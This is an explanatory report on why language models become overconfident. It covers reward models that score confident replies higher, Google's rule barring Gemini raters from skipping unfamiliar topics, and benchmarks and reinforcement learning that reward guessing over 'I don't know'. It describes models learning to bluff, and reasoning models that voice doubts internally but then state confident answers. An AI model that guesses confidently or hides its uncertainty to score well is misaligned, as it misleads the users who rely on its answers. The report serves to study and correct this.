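RLHF can increase a model's confidence even when a confident tone isn't rewarded. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.1. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, full optimization multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 80%. If A is still right 60% of the time, the model has become overconfident.

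In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that models state in words and numbers. They asked two pairs of open-weight models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In each pair, the version trained on preferences gave mostly high ratings, while the one without that training gave a wider range of ratings.

They then checked whether reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. They took replies from a standard test set and made two copies of each, one with an added line stating high confidence (7 to 10) and one with a line stating low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the test set marked the original reply as the worse of its pair. The two copies were otherwise identical, so differences in quality can't explain this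 result, though they might explain the dataset counts.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on copies like these. (PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.) It teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that annotators chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

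r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90%. A reply that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative.

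| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 0.589 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3% | 0.582 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1% | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6% | 0.584 |

Ordinary RLHF reduced the calibration error here, although Leng and colleagues describe RLHF as generally harmful. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the error fell on four of six datasets for Llama 3 8B and rose slightly on five of six for Mistral 7B. Higher accuracy explains at least some of the improvement. On the commonsense questions, the model's accuracy rose by almost five points, while its average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level.

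PPO-C lowered the model's average confidence on these questions to about 82%, but the last column barely changed. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Results on the other datasets were mixed.

Applying the same idea to direct preference optimization worked better. On TruthfulQA, it cut Mistral 7B's calibration error from 29.1% to 10.4%, compared with 21.2% for ordinary preference training on the same extra data. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.573 to 0.623.

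None of these corrections uses the true answers. They treat a reply as good if annotators chose it or the reward model scored it above average. This makes them easy to apply, but if raters miss most of the errors in assertive replies, the training will sometimes reward high confidence in a false answer.

### Newer reward models

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested dates from 2023, but much stronger ones have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 model with four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used questions from four datasets on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is …") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …").

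A reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. All five models instead ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall. When the correct answer was hedged, they ranked it above a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct one (MMLU) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged (four datasets) | Same loss after correction |
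|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 37.6% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

The OpenAssistant model's accuracy dropped the least, but it had little room to drop, since the model picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges. The one exception to the general pattern was on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

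The bias hardly depended on whether a reward model ranked a question correctly. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions it ranked incorrectly, it did so 98.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. Much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention, they found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and scaled it to length 1 (p). Before the model computed its score, they removed the part of its activity h that lay along this direction:

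h − (p · h)p

With this change, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% on those it ranked incorrectly. The model evidently contained some information about which answers it was likely to get wrong, but its bias against hedging had masked that information. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

These results concern reward models only. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with either version, so they did not measure how much overconfidence the bias would cause. The bias may not come from human taste alone, because Skywork's developers used both people and AI to curate their preference data.

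### What the raters had been told

Zhou and colleagues did not compare the annotation instructions for their four datasets, so one or more sets of instructions might have told annotators to prefer direct answers. Anthropic's instructions for one of the four don't appear to have done so. According to Bai and colleagues, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and a worker could follow that instruction while slightly preferring answers without hedges.

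The study by Hosking and colleagues is the most informative about cause because they published their instructions. They told the people who rated quality to use "whatever criteria you think are important", and did not tell them to prefer assertive replies or mark down abstention. Yet of the ten kinds of error in an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

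The people who marked errors had a rule that resembles a ban on abstention. Their instructions listed refusing a reasonable request as an error but added that "a poor quality attempt" was allowed. The quality raters worked separately and never saw this rule, so it can't explain their low scores for refusals.

The error markers also had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which should have protected cautious replies. They still missed most of the factual errors, perhaps because they worked quickly. At £0.60 per pair of replies and a median of more than £13 an hour, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error. Workers agreed much more about refusals than about facts, since they could spot a refusal without looking anything up.

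Instructions can still make some difference. Workers who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other workers' scores did. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly paid annotators, and Zhou and colleagues suggest teaching annotators about the bias against uncertainty. InstructGPT's labelers were told to reward humility, which may have made the model hedge too much.

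The bias in this evidence therefore probably comes from raters' own preferences and the difficulty of checking facts, which ordinary guidelines did not correct. Hedged answers can lose even without a ban on hedging, though a ban could make the problem worse.

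## Google's raters: from skipping to rating everything

In December 2024, Google told contractors who rated replies from its Gemini chatbot to stop skipping replies on subjects they did not understand. People who can't check a reply may judge it by its tone, so the rule could strengthen raters' existing bias against hedged answers. The evidence comes from internal guidelines that journalists saw, interviews with raters and Google's statements. No one has published a measurement of how the rule affected Gemini.

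### Rating Bard's answers in minutes

Alba's (2023) Bloomberg article, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described the instructions given to raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Raters could have as little as three minutes to check an answer. They judged helpfulness by qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to watch for misleading information, but could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search" and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

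One sample answer in the guidelines, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. The guidelines identified the error but treated it as "minor in the context of answering the question".

That is a sensible judgment of a single answer, because someone who asks who Jackson was can do without the exact year. As a general rule, though, it removes the penalty for guessing at details. Suppose a correct date earns a point for specificity (a = 1), leaving the date out earns nothing (c = 0), and a wrong date loses nothing (b = 0). The break-even threshold, (b + c) / (a + b), is then zero, so a model does best by adding a date however unsure it is. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that such tools would increasingly appear to give correct details when they were not.

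Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarizes a 2023 investigation by the news site Insider. Raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Some said they were guessing and had no time to research technical subjects, and one described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". The no-skip rule came later, so it can't be the only cause of uninformed ratings.

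### The December 2024 rule

The no-skip rule applied to contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new wording. Previously, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were supposed to skip the task. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject.

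Raters could now skip a task only if a large part of it was missing, such as the whole prompt or reply, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could once have skipped a niche cardiology question but now had to rate the answer.

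One contractor objected that skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". OpenAI had likewise told InstructGPT's labelers to skip evaluations outside their expertise. The accuracy Google lost depends on how often skipped tasks had reached an expert, and no figures on this are public.

Under the rule, raters could still admit ignorance in a note, but they also had to give a rating. The quoted instructions did not tell them to mark Gemini down for saying "I don't know".

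### What the raters describe

For the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. Their accounts are often anonymous and come mostly from people unhappy with the job. They show what some raters experienced, but not how common it was.

One rater on the US west coast said he received several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. Two recent ones were about astrophysics and math, of which he said he had "no knowledge", and he was told to check the answers' accuracy. If his account is right, he was told to do more than rate the parts he understood.

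Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024, had to enter details about chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert. She imagined a person who had just been diagnosed searching for the information she was editing. The no-skip rule may not have covered this task, since she was entering information rather than rating a reply. But a mistake could be more serious than a bad rating, because she was supplying the content herself.

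Another rater said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started. Within that limit, she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so if a reply made 30 factual claims, she would have 26 seconds to check each one, down from 56. Jackson-Artis said that managers first told her to put quality before quantity, and later to "just get the numbers done".

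When raters disagreed, they held consensus meetings. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that more motivated people may sway the group. These meetings can also hide doubt, because if an unsure rater gives in, the final data shows two people who agree.

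*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) suggests that time pressure is common in this kind of work. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the report. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. The union has an interest in the findings, and it recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not represent the whole workforce.

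### Google's replies

Google has repeatedly denied that the ratings directly affect its models. In 2023, it told Alba that they "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. In December 2024, it told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. It gave Bansal much the same answer in 2025.

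Google also says that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. In 2023, the company suggested that some raters who worried about accuracy had been hired to judge tone and presentation instead.

Google's most specific defense of the no-skip rule is that raters judge only the parts they understand, so the change need not make Gemini less accurate. Someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still tell whether a reply is badly formatted or fails to address the question, and Google loses that information if they skip the task. Google could also use the raters' notes to decide which ratings to ignore when it measures accuracy. With separate scores for facts and format, the new rule could even produce better data than the old one. Flanigan and Si's simulations support this, since their program learned more from reports of indecision than from data that left them out.

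This defense works less well if raters have to choose one of two replies, because a single choice covers both the parts a rater understands and the parts they don't. One of Bansal's interviewees described making such a choice, then rating the chosen reply for guideline violations.

Separating content from style also helps less with overconfidence than with accuracy. "It is" and "I think it is" can introduce the same fact and differ partly in style, so a rater who judges only the writing can still reward the more confident version. Google could prevent this by telling raters to value appropriate hedges, but the published excerpts contain no such instruction.

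Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. The benchmark tests whether a model's replies are accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to be satisfactory. It doesn't depend on GlobalLogic's raters, but it only checks replies based on supplied material, so it would not catch a false medical claim that a model made from memory.

### How the rule could affect Gemini

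The rule could make Gemini overconfident only if raters who lack expertise prefer confident replies, Google treats their ratings like any others, and those ratings influence how the company trains or selects its models.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies about an obscure subject, one that is confident but false and one that admits ignorance. Twenty of the raters know the subject, and 18 of these prefer the honest reply, so the overall result depends on the other 80.

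| The 80 raters who don't know the subject | Votes for the honest reply | Votes for the confident reply | Log-odds for the honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the task, or Google discards their ratings | 18 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Toss coins | 58 | 42 | 0.32 |
| Choose the confident reply 60% of the time | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Choose the confident reply 70% of the time | 42 | 58 | −0.32 |

If Google uses the notes to discard uninformed ratings, the no-skip rule does no harm in this example. If it ignores the notes, a fairly mild preference for confident answers among the 80 is enough to cancel the experts' judgment.

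No public evidence shows what happens to the notes raters leave. Raters told Alba in 2023 that they could communicate with Google only through a comments field on each task, and that they did not know where their feedback went. This does not show that Google ignored the comments.

The evidence on whether ratings reach training is better, though still indirect. A few weeks before the rule changed, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024) stated that human reviewers, including outside contractors, helped improve the company's models through their "review, rating and rewrites". Evaluators also suggested better replies, which went into a dataset for models to learn from. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) still describes using reviewers' suggestions to help Google's models respond better.

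Some GlobalLogic raters did similar work. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) interviewed a former rater who had graded and rewritten replies and drafted instructions used to train Google's products. There is therefore documentation of how rewritten replies are used in training, but it is less clear how ratings are used.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "human-preference data" among the data used to train the model after pretraining, and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods used to reduce risks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also lists human-preference data for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither document identifies the people whose preferences Google used, so they may not have been GlobalLogic's raters.

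Google's denials could be consistent with all of this. Google may use some people's ratings only for measurement and other people's for training. "Directly" may also mean only that no single rating changes a model. Google has long said, similarly, that its search raters' scores don't directly affect search rankings. Yet *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google uses their combined scores to test and train its ranking systems. In its 2023 statement about Bard, Google also said that the ratings provided "more precise feedback to improve these models".

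Ratings can influence Gemini even if Google uses them only for measurement. If Google tests two versions and releases the one with higher ratings, raters who like confident replies will favor the more confident version. This is a weaker influence than training on the ratings, because Google can choose only between versions it has already built.

Non-expert raters elsewhere apparently prefer confident replies, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive ones. Google's raters describe haste and guessing, but their accounts don't show whether they favored confident replies when they guessed.

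The best evidence of the rule's effect would be a change in Gemini. By late 2026, Google's newest models guessed much less often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. These models came out almost two years after the rule, so their results don't show its immediate effect, but they are evidence against any large, lasting harm. Google could test the rule more directly by training two reward models, one on all the ratings and one without those where the rater noted a lack of knowledge. If the first model scored correct but hedged replies lower than the second did, the uninformed ratings would be the likely cause.

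### Later changes and other companies

Google does not appear to have restored the permission to skip. The west coast rater was still receiving questions outside his expertise nine months after the change. GlobalLogic did change other instructions in that time, telling raters in April 2025 that a model could repeat a user's hate speech or lies without committing a safety violation. One worker told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently, so Google may have revised the no-skip rule without announcing it.

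Written no-skip rules are harder to find at other companies. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of workers at 28 vendors, more than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time allowed was too short. Many data workers can therefore avoid some tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether they can do so when they lack the knowledge to answer.

Vendors can also lose expert judgment without such a rule. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this work, said a non-specialist had marked down one of their responses. Managers suggested that the specialist produce more good work to raise their average instead of dealing with an appeal. A worker with a PhD said recruiters had sought biology experts, then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

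Higher pay might attract more specialists. Bitter (2026), in *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, interviewed four current and former workers at Uber's AI training business, who said it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held. But an expert in one field still needs a way to skip questions from another, as the physicist given a cardiology question would.

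## Benchmarks and automatic graders that give no credit for "I don't know"

If raters have as little direct influence on Gemini as Google says, their instructions can't be the main reason such a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on annotators. They argue that pretraining makes false statements likely, and that developers have little reason to train the guessing away when tests count only right answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, restates the argument and adds experiments.

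### How pretraining produces errors

Large pretrained models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas each birthday has to be memorized. Kalai and colleagues turn this difference into a proof with three main steps:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to match how often statements occur in text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text very badly, so pretraining moves the model away from that behavior.
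2. Anyone can use the model's probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. In the proof, half the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.
3. If the model can't tell true from false, many true statements fall below the cut-off. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. But most of the low-probability statements it could write are false, so it makes errors.

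The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because only half of the statements in the sorting test are true, so missing 30% of them adds only 15 percentage points to the sorting error rate. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own text above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

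For facts without a pattern, the proof gives a simpler rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If you remove one random example from the text, there is a 20% chance that its fact disappears completely. A new example is much like the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that its fact was not in the training text. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention.

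The exact bound is weaker than the rule of thumb when there is little data. With N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once, the error rate for birthdays is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, this gives about 18% with a hundred million examples but only 8% with one million.

The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and plenty of correct uses of "I don't know", so adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. But the bound applies only to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated while reducing its errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kang and colleagues' matched labels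 made a real model behave somewhat more like that program.

Models also make errors that the rarity of facts doesn't explain. Most articles and books appear repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent such information poorly. Similarly, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and correctly counts one.

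### Tests that reward a guess

Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining, and they judge their progress partly by benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software. Nine of the ten grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

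The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language-model graders also sometimes mark wrong answers, especially long ones, as right, which further rewards bluffing.

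There are exceptions. HELM, the project behind one of the four leaderboards, also runs a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but lists it on a separate safety leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error does not measure hallucination, though, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated.

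The break-even formula shows why the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers, t/(1 − t), makes t the threshold. With a = 1, c = 0 and b = t/(1 − t), it gives

b / (1 + b) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, it should deduct three points for an error to encourage models to answer only when they are more than 75% sure. Keeping one point for a correct answer but giving 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, and may be easier to understand.

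A comparison that OpenAI published with the 2025 paper shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to OpenAI's figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
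| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the more cautious model would have scored higher by never answering, so by that standard it was still overconfident.

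Kalai and colleagues later tested whether GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. In their run, it got 16.0% of the questions right and abstained on 63.2%. When they told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should guess, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so most of its abstentions had avoided errors. It overtook o4-mini, whose accuracy barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.2%.

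These comparisons show that accuracy scores favor guessing, but they don't show that such scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores, so a reward for guessing affects the model even if nobody trains it on the test. This is plausible, but they did not test it by developing one model to maximize accuracy and another under scoring that penalizes wrong answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

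### Telling the model what an error costs

Penalties alone don't establish how cautious a model should be, since a confidence threshold that suits a medical question would be too high for a quiz. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". The model can then adjust to the stakes, as students do in an exam with negative marking.

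They tried this on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives scores out of 100, with one point deducted for each error in the last three columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with the check |
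|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The first two columns show why a developer might reject the check. It prevents errors but lowers the accuracy of all four models, which developers often advertise. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check raises every score.

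The third and fourth columns use the same questions and models, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the payoffs. Telling the models the penalty for an error raised their net scores by between 3 and 20 points, which shows that written instructions can reduce guessing without new training. But the models still guessed far too often. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

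Kalai and colleagues also report that open rubrics favor the check when errors carry no penalty. This part of the result is less convincing because they changed the method. A model told to guess can't sensibly abstain, so the check instead had it choose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by a point or two, but it would presumably have done so without a stated rule too.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Their scheme also classifies replies as right, wrong or abstaining, which leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". They accept that a test with an unstated penalty could usefully measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

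Some evaluations already use a fixed penalty. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 deducts one point per error, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold is too low for some subjects, but Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than a threshold of zero.

### Rewards from an answer checker

Right-or-wrong scoring affects a model more directly when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They often do so for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. No person rates the replies, so if the model learns to guess, a rater's taste for confident prose can't be the cause. Kang and colleagues had already shown on a small scale that a model learns to guess when abstaining is penalized as heavily as an error.

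In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, researchers at the University of Southern California trained four open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned 0 points, the same as a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point.

The four models soon abstained far less often. On word problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterward. The other three models' rates fell to 1% or less.

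The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
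| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain on them. The largest drop in accuracy was 10 points, on a set of 40 competition problems.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward did not require that. It gave credit for "I don't know" only if a problem had no answer. When a model could not solve a solvable problem, abstaining still earned nothing and a guess might earn a point. SQuAD 2.0 also gives credit for abstaining only on unanswerable questions. The study's factual test questions, such as where all aliens are located, don't measure whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge, because nobody knows the answers. The study reports no results for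 factual questions that have answers, so a model that abstained on 99% of the unanswerable ones may have become too cautious about facts in general.

Some of the training problems were also mislabeled. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and a manual check of a sample found that about 87% were sound. With the rest, the reward could have taught a model to say "I don't know" to problems it could solve.

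For *AbstentionBench*, researchers at Meta tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. On average, two models trained to reason at length abstained when they should have 24% less often than the ordinary chat models they were made from, and the decline extended to mathematics and science. With more room to reason, one of them got more answers right but did not get better at abstaining, and on one dataset it got worse.

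The reasoning often mentioned doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. In both cases, the problem seems to have been a lack of incentive to abstain more than an inability to recognize when to do so. Instructions describing when to abstain helped on AbstentionBench, and stating the payoffs helped on SimpleQA.

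The most useful evidence for separating the effects of human data from those of automatic rewards comes from Tülu 3, a group of open-weight models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The Meta researchers found that abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which usually depend on annotators' work, then declined during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

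The important exception was that supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse at noticing when a question lacked essential details, like the dog's weight. AbstentionBench suggests that the example data contained too few such questions. If so, the gap had the effect one would expect from a rule requiring an answer, whether or not such a rule caused it. The Tülu results cover one family of models, and AbstentionBench as a whole tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Its automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

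Automatic rewards do not have to favor guessing. A developer could ask the model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward could then be

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q = p. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.09 if it stated 30% confidence and −0.27 if it stated 90%. This scheme uses the true answer, unlike Leng and colleagues' corrections. It still requires an answer to every question, but users can see which answers to doubt.

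### How often models guessed in late 2026

Developers have not all responded to these incentives in the same way. The firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its headline figure is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

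wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. By this definition, GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 33% and o4-mini's would be 99%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

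A high rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude would rank first on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but Gemini ranks first by net score. The two would tie if the penalty for an error were about half a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about one third. Someone might therefore prefer Claude if they can easily check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

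A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, and one that never answered would score 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores are now around 50, even though the current version omits questions that had become too easy.

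Developers' own hallucination rates can look very different from those in AA-Omniscience. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% on the day of the announcement, and revised it again later. Such figures are comparable with AA-Omniscience's only if they come from similar questions and also exclude correct answers from the calculation.

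### The rules behind the answer keys

Even when benchmarks contribute to overconfidence, written rules are part of the explanation, because people write the tests. For example, SQuAD's original answer key had no "no answer" option because of the instructions given to crowdworkers. WildBench's grading rubric is much like a rater's guideline, except that a language model follows it. It ranks an unhelpful reply below a helpful one with factual errors, and the guidelines for Google's Bard similarly treated a wrong date as minor. If a developer trains or selects models with such a test, a rule written once by the test's designers can have more influence than instructions to thousands of raters.

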